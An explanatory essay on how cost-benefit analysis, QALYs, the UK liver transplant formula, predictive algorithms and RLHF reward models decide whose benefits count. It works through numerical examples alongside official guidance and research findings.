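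Suppose the two households in the lorry case were the only ones. Rejecting the project protects the poorer household but gives up a net gain of £100. If the council approved the project instead, the government could raise the tax on an income of £60,000 by £250 and cut the tax on £15,000 by the same amount. Both households would then be £50 better off than without the project.

The tax change wouldn't discourage work either. The project alone widens the gap between the households by £500, and the tax change narrows it by £500, so the reward for earning more stays the same. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a rule favouring poorer people also reduces the reward for earning more, just as an income tax does. If the rule also blocks worthwhile projects, it does more damage than a tax that redistributes the same amount.

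Weights can also lead a government to approve wasteful projects. At η = 1, a project that took £300 from the richer household and gave £80 to the poorer one would pass, because the weighted gain of 160 exceeds the weighted loss of 150. If the government instead taxed the richer household £300 and lost half of the money in the transfer, the poorer household would still get £150. The project is hard to justify where such a transfer is available.

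This defence works only if somebody changes the taxes. If nobody does, the poorer household is £200 worse off, much like the cloth-makers in Waldmann's example. The same people may keep losing if richer people can offer more for each project, as they can for policing, so gains from other projects may not make up for their losses.

The tax system also can't compensate everyone who loses. Income tax depends on what people earn, not on whether lorries use their street, so a tax cut for everybody on £15,000 would mostly go to households that never experienced the noise. And there is no world government to tax rich countries and compensate poor ones for climate damage. Relying on taxes to compensate losers is therefore a weak defence of climate models that ignore income differences.

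Money is also a poor substitute for some losses. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed by a lorry, and each would pay £200 to remove it. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. In a richer district, where people would pay £600 each, they would pay £6 million. A safety barrier costing £4 million would pass a cost-benefit test in the richer district and fail in the poorer one, although it would prevent as many deaths in either.

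A defender of unweighted totals could say that the poorer residents would rather have the money than the barrier, so the government should give them the money. This is reasonable if the money arrives and the residents understand the risk they are accepting. It is less convincing if the government provides neither the money nor the barrier, because no later payment can compensate someone who dies.

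Governments can avoid the problem by giving every death the same monetary value. If they also applied income weights, a death in the poorer district would count for more than one in the richer district. Anyone using weights needs to check whether the monetary values have already been adjusted for income.

### Official guidance in the US and the UK

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on how to analyse proposed regulations. The office published a draft revision in April 2023 that allowed distributional weights. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the final version of November 2023 kept the recommendations on weighting. The weights had the same form as the formula above and compared each group's median income with the US median.

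Critics objected that the weights would make decisions less transparent. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), at George Washington University, argued that they would make a decision look scientific when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". Blomquist, in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, wanted the main estimates to use conventional market values, with separate figures for the effects on particular groups. Separate figures make it easier to see who gains and who loses, but an unweighted total also contains a value judgement.

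After the administration changed, the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), signed on 31 January, directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. On 8 April, the office's director, Vought (2025), also revoked the 2023 edition of a companion circular on federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 edition in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

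The UK still allows weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (February 2026), which government departments must follow when they plan significant public spending, sets η at 1.3. Analysts first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of each household. They may then apply the weights, but they must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones. If the national median were £30,000 and the incomes in the lorry example were already adjusted, they would report an unweighted total of +£100 and a weighted total of −£371.

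Officials then have to use their own judgement, because neither figure is enough to decide the matter. Under the Green Book, they should not reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, and they should consider distribution among other factors. The Green Book also defines social value as value to UK residents, so the total excludes people in other countries.

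The Treasury has used a different value of η, 1, when comparing people now with richer people in the future. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both purposes. They accept that inequality between people alive today and inequality between generations are different questions, but defend a common value because it is simpler.

Even with an agreed value of η, analysts need to know who ends up with the benefit. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) presents research on a method for weighting the effects of transport schemes, including benefits that pass from one market into another. If a new bus route saves a tenant £200 a year and the landlord then raises the rent by £150, the landlord gets most of the gain. Weighting the whole £200 by the tenant's income would greatly overstate how much the scheme helps poor households.

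## Who gains when benefit is measured in health?

Health services can keep patients' incomes out of the calculation by measuring benefit in healthy years instead of pounds. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year of life by a score for the patient's health. Full health scores 1, death scores 0, and a state that people consider worse than death scores below 0. Four years at a score of 0.5 make 2 QALYs, as do two years in full health.

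Most scores come from surveys of the public. In one common method, the time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers six gives the state a score of 0.6.

A banker and a cleaner who each gain five healthy years add the same number of QALYs, regardless of how much either could pay. But maximising QALYs favours patients who can gain many years or large improvements in health over patients who can't.

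### Ten years with a disability

Suppose a hospital can save only one of two patients, and either would live ten more years if saved. One would be in full health, and the other would still have a lasting disability that puts their quality of life at 0.6. Saving the first patient adds 10 QALYs and saving the second adds 6, so a hospital that maximises QALYs saves the first. It would still save the first patient if that patient had only seven years to gain.

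The philosopher John Harris objected to this in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987), and the problem became known as double jeopardy. The second patient already has a disability and then gets lower priority for rescue because of it. Harris held that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to do so, however long or healthy their remaining life would be. This principle removes the bias, but taken strictly it also gives the hospital no reason to prefer someone who would live for twenty years over someone who would live for two months.

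Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson defended QALYs in 1995 with an argument much like Harsanyi's. People who did not know whether they would have a disability would want the hospital to save whoever had the most to gain, because that gives each of them the best prospects. Harris can answer that the patient who turns out to be disabled still loses, and that having had good prospects is little comfort to someone the hospital lets die.

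People who live with a disability often rate their own health higher than the public does, so letting them set the scores would bring the 6 QALYs closer to 10. It would also reduce the measured benefit of a cure. At a score of 0.6, a treatment that restores full health for ten years adds 4 QALYs. If the score were 1, the two patients would have an equal claim to rescue, but curing the disability would add no QALYs.

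The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, has tried to avoid this problem since 2018 by publishing a second figure beside its QALY results. In that figure, every added year of life counts the same, whatever the patient's disability, so the two patients would tie. The figure also counts improvements in health during the years patients would have lived anyway. But a drug that adds ten comfortable years scores no higher than one that adds ten years of severe pain.

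Defenders also point out that health services mostly use QALYs to compare treatments, not patients. If a service approves a heart drug, disabled people with heart disease get it too. But disabled people can still lose out when everyone who needs a drug has a lasting disability. Suppose a drug costs £200,000 and extends life by ten years. That is £20,000 per QALY if patients return to full health, but about £33,000 if their disability means each year counts as only 0.6 of a QALY. A service might pay £20,000 per QALY but not £33,000.

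### Who has had a fair innings?

A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who would each gain 5 QALYs also count equally under the plain sum. The health economist Alan Williams, a leading advocate of QALYs, argued in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) that they should not. His "fair innings" argument is that everyone is entitled to something like a normal lifetime of health, most of which the 70-year-old has already had. Williams therefore wanted to give more weight to gains for people who can expect fewer QALYs over their whole lives.

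This applies the priority view to people's lifetimes instead of their present condition, and the two approaches can conflict. A 70-year-old who will die next month without treatment is worse off today than a 30-year-old with three years left, but has had a much better life overall in terms of health.

The fair innings argument can also help people with lifelong disabilities. Suppose one 50-year-old has always been in full health and another has had a disability with a score of 0.6 since birth, so they have had 50 and 30 QALYs. Ten more years would bring them to 60 and 36, a gain of a fifth for each. A planner who maximised the product of their lifetime totals would be indifferent between them, and one who used an α above 1 would save the disabled person. The argument would give almost no help to a 50-year-old who became disabled last year, because their total so far is close to 50.

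Williams recognised that his argument would also give men some priority over women, because men tend to die younger. Many people who accept the argument when it favours the young won't accept it when it favours men, and they then have to explain which differences in lifespan are unfair.

### Severity weights in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS in England on which treatments are worth their price. For many years it accepted most new treatments if they cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the UK government agreed to raise this range to £25,000 to £35,000, as part of a deal on medicines with the United States.

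NICE departs from a plain sum of QALYs by giving extra weight to treatments for severe conditions, as it has done since 2022. It measures severity by how many of patients' remaining QALYs the condition takes away under existing care.

| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of remaining QALYs lost | Number of QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 85% | fewer than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
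| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 or more |

NICE bases the weight on either the number of QALYs lost or the share lost, whichever gives the higher weight. Suppose one disease strikes 30-year-olds who would otherwise have 21 QALYs ahead of them, and another strikes 75-year-olds who would otherwise have 8. (NICE discounts future years, so these totals are lower than the number of years people expect to live.) Each disease takes away nine tenths of those QALYs, a share that gives both groups a weight of 1.2. But the younger patients lose 18.9 QALYs, which raises their weight to 1.7, while the older patients lose 7.2 and stay at 1.2. Counting QALYs lost favours the young, as a fair innings rule would, but using the share lost as well lets older people qualify for extra weight.

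Severity weights can more than offset a low score for disability. If the £200,000 drug treats a condition severe enough for a weight of 1.7, its 6 QALYs count as 10.2, and its cost per QALY falls from about £33,000 to about £19,600.

Whenever a health service with a fixed budget buys a new drug, it has to give up some existing care, so other patients lose health. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent. On that estimate, when the NHS spends £30,000 on a drug that adds one QALY, other patients lose about 2.3 QALYs. NICE can't identify those patients, so it can't tell whether they too are severely ill and would deserve a higher weight.

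### Legal limits in the United States

American lawmakers have restricted the use of QALYs instead of reweighting them. In an early dispute, Oregon wanted to rank treatments and have Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, cover only those near the top. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, partly because it thought a survey used in the ranking undervalued life with a disability.

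The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65, from using a threshold of dollars per QALY to decide what it covers. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but not on the basis of research that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services barred organisations that receive its money from denying someone treatment by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

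These laws directly address double jeopardy, but they don't remove scarcity. An insurer that can't use QALYs still has to turn some treatments down, and it may do so by a method that is harder to examine.

### The UK's liver formula

The same questions arise when a service chooses between individual patients. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults in the UK were on the active waiting list for a liver, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026).

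Until 2018, donated livers in the UK went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by how badly they needed a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, then introduced a national ranking based on how much each patient would benefit. It expected the change to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list (*National Liver Offering Scheme*). The ranking mainly covers livers from brain-dead donors, and centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

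A 2021 methods paper, also titled NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, defines the Transplant Benefit Score behind the ranking:

score = predicted five-year survival with this liver − predicted five-year survival on the waiting list

When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a score in days for each compatible patient and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score.

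Both predictions stop at five years, so 40 years of life after a transplant count as five. This limit can cancel the advantage younger patients would be expected to have because they have more years to gain. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The table shows how much each gains depending on how many years the formula counts.

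| Years counted | 30-year-old's gain | 65-year-old's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 17 | 14 |
| 40 | 37 | 14 |

With a five-year limit, the older patient gains twice as much, because the limit leaves out most of the younger patient's extra years after the transplant but counts all three years the younger patient could survive without one. Raising the limit to ten years wouldn't change the order in this example. Reversing the order would take a smaller increase if the older patient were likely to die within ten years of the transplant.

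Researchers in Edinburgh found the same pattern when they modelled scores using the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease. These are the median figures for two age groups:

| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Predicted survival without one | 263 days | 861 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

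Each score differs slightly from the gap between the two rows above it because every figure is a separate median. The two groups' predicted survival differs by only 26 days with a transplant, but by 598 days without one. Nearly all of the difference in scores therefore comes from how long patients were predicted to survive on the waiting list.

No improvement in the transplant could close the gap. Five years is about 1,826 days, so even if a new liver guaranteed survival for the whole period, a younger patient expected to live 861 days without one would score only 965.

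The older patients did not have more severe liver disease on the measure UK doctors use, which combines several blood test results. The median was 56 in both groups. Yet some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get a liver with a combined result below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a result above 60. The American and Eurotransplant schemes, which the researchers used for comparison, did not give priority by age.

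A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were (quoted in Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). The Edinburgh figures suggest that scoring high enough was very hard for these patients, though perhaps not impossible.

The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients also widened. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and under the new scheme they waited 156 days longer. The headline is misleading because the gap, not the wait, grew almost fourfold. Sarah Meredith, one of the patients the BBC interviewed, was 31 and had been on the list for two years because of a complication of cystic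 fibrosis.

### A warning from patients

Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that warned NHS Blood and Transplant in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that measuring benefit over only five years would understate it for younger patients. The group added that younger people had not yet had the chance to live their lives, and that long waits did more damage to their careers and families.

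These are different complaints. The first is that the score fails to measure life-years, which should matter to anyone who wants to maximise them. The second is close to the fair innings argument and would apply even if the formula counted every year correctly.

The developers seem to have chosen the five-year limit because of the records available, not because of a view about age. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. Seven patient organisations gave the same account in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), and pointed out that more data now exist.

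Some doctors have a further objection. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told BBC News that younger patients were often born with liver disease or developed it early, and had not brought it on by drinking or drug use. This is an argument about what patients deserve, which the score leaves out. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. That may explain why the developers avoided the question, but it doesn't show that what patients deserve is irrelevant.

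### In defence of the score

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how they simulated three ways of ranking past patients: by survival on the waiting list, by survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. They compared deaths on the list and total life-years under each, and chose to rank by the difference. In the scheme's first two years, fewer patients died waiting, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became similar across age groups.

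It is harder to say how much of this the score caused. The scheme replaced regional allocation with a national list at the same time, which let very ill patients receive livers from other parts of the country. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, and a better estimate of who was close to death, explain the improvement. Since predicted survival after a transplant barely varies between patients, the score mostly measures need rather than benefit.

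Later results are also less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* from October 2025. Since the scheme began, the share has varied from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. Survival a year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

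Saving whoever would die first is a defensible aim. If a 65-year-old has one year to live and a 30-year-old has three, giving the first liver to the older patient may save both, if another arrives in time for the younger one. If the younger patient gets the first liver, the older one is more likely to die. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, gave BBC News a similar reason, saying that the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list.

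The argument weakens when the queue never clears, because new patients with less time left keep joining, and each can overtake someone younger who has already waited for years. Heaton warned that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely. One woman told the BBC that she had waited almost four years.

### A review of the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a review of the scheme, and PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025 describes what the draft report recommended. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. According to the charity, the draft recommended that:

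- the new score should not use age as an "unadjusted variable"
- a score based on need should include quality of life and more clinical factors than the existing blood-test measure
- patients should have a way to appeal
- patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.

A score based openly on need would change the aim, or at least describe more accurately what the present formula does. Including quality of life would also work differently here than in Harris's case. A transplant usually relieves the exhaustion and constant itching that some patients describe, so a patient who suffers badly while waiting would gain more from a liver and should move up the list. A disability that lasts after the operation would lower a patient's priority only if the formula also adjusted the years after the transplant for quality.

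Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the reviewers had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing the changes. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, had told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. That is true as long as livers are scarce, but the present formula also favours some groups at the expense of others, so his point is not a reason to keep it.

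Age has also affected priority for heart transplants. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. In December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts.

### When cost stands in for need

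*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 American study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, shows how a poor measure of need can disadvantage people by race. Hospitals used the commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help, such as additional nursing support, to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

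Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per person each year than that of equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same predicted cost.

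Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. When a model predicted costs, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group, and when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 27%. The 46.5% figure came from the simulated correction, so it is not a forecast of what a retrained model would have achieved. The algorithm's developer then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted health. This version reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

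### Value, proxy or prediction?

People may call all of these cases bias, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

| Fault | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The liver formula predicted that cancer would lengthen patients' survival on the list | More accurate predictions |
| Mismatched proxy | Hospitals used cost to measure need | A measure closer to the intended benefit |
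| Contestable value | QALYs count ten years with a disability as less than ten years without | A decision about whose benefits should count for more |

The clearest error involves cancer. Narayanan and colleagues report that changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", and nothing else, increased the patient's predicted survival without a transplant. For the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022.

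Predicting survival without a transplant is difficult because the sickest patients tend to get one and so leave the waiting-list data, which makes waiting look safer than it is. According to the methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant originally corrected for this by giving more weight to the records of similar patients who stayed on the list. Few people wait more than two years, so its statisticians used other registries and clinical knowledge to estimate the rest of the survival curve. The Edinburgh researchers warned that such limits might make the predicted benefits inaccurate. Part of the gap between 263 and 861 days could therefore also be an error.

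Better predictions would not remove the faults in the other two rows. The cost algorithm already predicted costs fairly well. A formula that predicted perfectly who would be alive in five years would still leave out everything that happened after that.

Whether a problem lies in the proxy or in the value behind it depends on what the people in charge are trying to achieve. If the aim is to gain as many life-years as possible, the five-year limit is a mismatched proxy. If the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, the limit does much less harm, because the score then ranks people mainly by how soon they would die. NHS Blood and Transplant stated both aims. A low score for disability can be faulty both as a proxy and as a value. The public may misjudge how good life with a particular disability is, but Harris would object to the score even if it were accurate.

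Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the age gap in liver allocation. Collecting longer follow-up data would address the proxy, which stops at five years. Requiring recipients' ages to match a pattern that society accepts would put a value judgement into the constraints. The third option, removing age from the formula, is the one they like least, because other facts about a patient can reveal much the same information and the five-year limit would remain.

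Fixing the proxy would also expose the disagreement about values. If the formula counted every year of life, the 30-year-old in the earlier example would gain 37 years and the 65-year-old 14. The liver would go to the younger patient, who could have waited three years, and the older one would probably die within a year. Williams's argument supports that choice, but someone who thinks a liver should go to whoever will die first would find it as unfair as Meredith found her wait.

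## Whom does a model serve when it is trained on an average?

The liver formula and the hospitals' cost algorithm both relied on predictions. Developers build predictive models by maximising something too, usually the number of past cases the model gets right. If no available model is right about everyone, maximising that number also determines whose cases the model gets wrong.

Suppose a company must choose between two versions of a voice assistant. Of its 1,000 users, 900 speak with one accent and 100 with another, and each makes one request a day.

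| | Understood, 900 users | Understood, 100 users | Understood, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Version B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Version A correctly handles 915 requests a day and version B handles 900, so a company that maximises accuracy chooses A. With A, the larger group has 45 more requests handled correctly each day than with B, and the smaller group has 30 fewer.

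### Five assumptions behind accuracy

Rosenfeld and Xu's account of accuracy as a plain sum of welfare, with correct predictions as the scarce good, depends on five assumptions:

- Users benefit when the model is right about them.
- They all benefit by the same amount.
- Nothing matters except whether a prediction is right or wrong.
- The prediction itself is the decision.
- Every user has the same weight.

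The assumptions suit the voice assistant fairly well but fail in many other cases. If a bank's model correctly predicts that a borrower will default, the borrower would prefer a wrong prediction. In cancer screening, accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equal mistakes. If a hospital's model correctly predicts that 200 patients need a bed but there are only 100 beds, somebody still has to choose who gets one.

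A company can multiply each correct prediction by its value to the user instead of assuming that every user benefits equally. If being understood is worth twice as much to the 100 users, perhaps because more of them can't type, version A scores 975 and version B scores 990. The company now chooses B without giving anybody extra weight, because it is still adding up benefits. But Rosenfeld and Xu point out that only the users know these values and have a reason to exaggerate them.

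A more flexible model might make more correct predictions overall, covering 95% of each group. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that the usual aims of machine learning, such as fitting the data well and using more flexible models, affect how many users get correct predictions but not which users. A better model can therefore reduce the conflict between the groups without settling it.

### Do fairness constraints help the groups they compare?

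*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* treats a model's favourable decisions as the scarce good. Any model's decisions are optimal under some set of welfare weights, but a planner may want decisions that no available model can produce. For example, a bank that approves everyone with debts below some limit can't approve people who owe £10,000 and £30,000 while refusing someone who owes £20,000.

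The paper gives an algorithm that lists every set of decisions that models with a straight boundary can produce. The number of steps grows roughly as dn^d for n people with d recorded characteristics. For 1,000 people, that is about 3 billion steps with three characteristics and 10^31 with ten. A planner could therefore use the algorithm only on small problems.

Developers often keep accuracy as the objective and add a constraint that limits a difference between groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 50% of women and 80% of men. After the bank tightens the constraint, the new model approves 45% of women and 60% of men. The gap has halved, but both groups get fewer loans. This is called levelling down, and Parfit discusses it as a problem for egalitarians in his work on priority.

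*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* proves that this kind of result can occur with support vector machines, which separate two classes by drawing a boundary between them. In a test on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, the shares of women and men who got favourable decisions did not rise or fall steadily as the constraint tightened. Tightening it sometimes made the model fit the data less well without changing any decisions. In other cases, neither group gained and at least one lost. Always preferring the model with the stricter constraint will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle.

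The finding has limits. The constraint applied to an easier-to-compute proxy for the gap in favourable decisions, which may explain some of the odd results. The paper also counts every favourable decision as a benefit, although a loan can harm someone who can't repay it. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) cites the finding as a reason to put an explicit weight on welfare alongside profit.

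### When badly served users leave

The accuracy calculation assumes that the same people keep using the system. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when users who get poor results leave and the developer retrains the model on those who remain.

In one example, a model must give everybody the same number. The right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and each user's loss is the square of the error. If the groups are equal in size, the average loss is lowest when the model answers 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. The share of users who stay for the next round is e^(−loss), so 37% stay at a loss of 1.

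Suppose 1,000 new people join each group every round. The groups can stay level at about 1,582 users each only if nothing disturbs them. If chance produces 1,600 users in the +1 group and 1,564 in the other, the answer with the lowest average loss moves slightly above 0. More of the +1 group then stay, so after one round the difference grows from 36 users to about 40. It keeps growing until the model answers almost +1 to everyone. The −1 group's loss is then close to 4, and only about 2% of its members stay each round.

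The average loss falls throughout this process because the unhappiest users leave and are no longer counted. A developer who watched only the average would think the model was improving.

Hashimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users. The model at first served both groups about equally well. After 500 rounds, one group supplied almost none of the data, and the model served that group badly.

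Their remedy was to train the model for an unfavourable mix of users. The method minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the actual mix. This gives more weight to people with high losses, much as maximin would. The developer does not have to record who belongs to which group, and needs only a lower limit on the smallest group's share.

In a test with paid online workers, the method made minority users of a text autocomplete system more satisfied. Its guarantee is weaker when losses vary as much within groups as between them. The extra weight may then go to difficult sentences instead of badly served people.

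### How comparisons become a single score

Chatbot developers can't count correct answers when users want different things. They often ask people which of two answers they prefer, which is easier than asking them to rate an answer in numbers. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it on good examples of the task.
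2. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers train a reward model to give each answer a score that fits those choices.
3. Developers train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had after step 1.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

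chance of preferring A = e^(A's score) / (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))

The chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

Suppose 100 users compare two styles of answer, a short summary (X) and a set of detailed instructions (Y). Seventy gain 1 from X and nothing from Y, while the other 30 gain 4 from Y and nothing from X. If everybody picks the style that helps them, X wins 70% of the comparisons. The formula fits these choices when X's score is higher than Y's by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

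The average gain is 0.7 if everyone gets X and 1.2 if everyone gets Y. The reward model still scores X higher, because the comparisons record how many people prefer each style, not how much they gain from it.

| What decides the style | Share of answers in style X | Gain for each of the 70 | Gain for each of the 30 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Plain sum | 0% | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
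| Maximin | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Maximising the reward therefore follows neither the plain sum nor maximin. The maximin row applies only if the language model can vary its style from one answer to the next. If it had to use one style throughout, maximin would rank X and Y equally, because each leaves somebody with nothing.

The penalty in step 3 is meant to limit how far the model drifts, but it also affects how often the minority gets useful answers. If the language model starts by using both styles equally often and the penalty has a strength of 1, the trained model uses X for 70% of its answers and Y for 30%. This split happens to maximise the Nash product of the 100 users' gains. With a penalty a tenth as strong, fewer than one answer in 4,000 is in style Y.

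The result becomes harder to correct when users leave. If 15 of the 30 users who prefer Y stop using the chatbot, X wins 82% of the remaining comparisons. Even the plain sum now favours X, because the remaining users gain 70 in total from X and 60 from Y.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but some poorer students miss information they badly need.

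They then prove more generally that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count if every pair of answers comes up equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Borda count is a long-established voting rule, but developers who pool comparisons may not realise they have chosen one.

The Borda count of an answer depends on which other answers people see. Suppose the developer adds Z and W, two worse versions of Y. The 70 users rank the styles X, Y, Z, W, and the 30 users rank them Y, Z, W, X.

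| Styles compared | X's average share of wins | Y's average share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 70% | 30% |
| X, Y and Z | 70% | 65% |
| X, Y, Z and W | 70% | 77% |

Y overtakes X although nobody has changed their mind about either. Whoever selects the answers for comparison can therefore influence which one wins. The 70 users could also make X win again by pretending that Y was their least favourite, which would reduce Y's share to 30%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that such incentives could make people misreport their preferences.

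Pooled comparisons rank answers by average benefit if people's disagreements resemble random noise of the same kind for every answer. But no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons in every case. For example, if the 30 users gained 2 from Y instead of 4, the average gain from Y would be 0.6 and X would be better on average, but the comparisons would be the same.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. One could also defend counting each comparison equally as democratic, like majority voting. That would defend the procedure without showing that X does more good.

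Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for a way to detect disagreement that the data don't label. They trained reward models on a dataset in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data.

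They then trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. The harmful answer now ranked higher in 13% of cases, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This approach penalises an answer that some people might strongly object to, even if most like it. It doesn't identify who would object, so a developer would still have to decide whether the objection should count.

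### How far below the best average can training fall?

Real users don't always choose the answer that helps them more, but their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers X will sometimes pick Y, while someone who strongly prefers X rarely will. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each user separately instead of to everyone at once.

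If the gains in the example are used as the scores, each of the 70 users picks X 73% of the time, and each of the 30 picks Y 98% of the time. X still wins, but its share of wins falls from 70% to 52% because stronger feelings now count for more. The effect levels off quickly, since someone who gained 40 from Y could hardly pick it more often than someone who gains 4.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit a method achieves. In the example, the ratio is 1.2/0.7, about 1.7. Their limits on distortion depend on β, which measures how consistently people choose when benefits run from 0 to 1. Rescaling the example's gains so that the largest is 1 gives a β of 4.

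| β | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | almost always | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column applies when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. The last column applies when the language model can move any distance from its starting point. The limits are worse when people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care.

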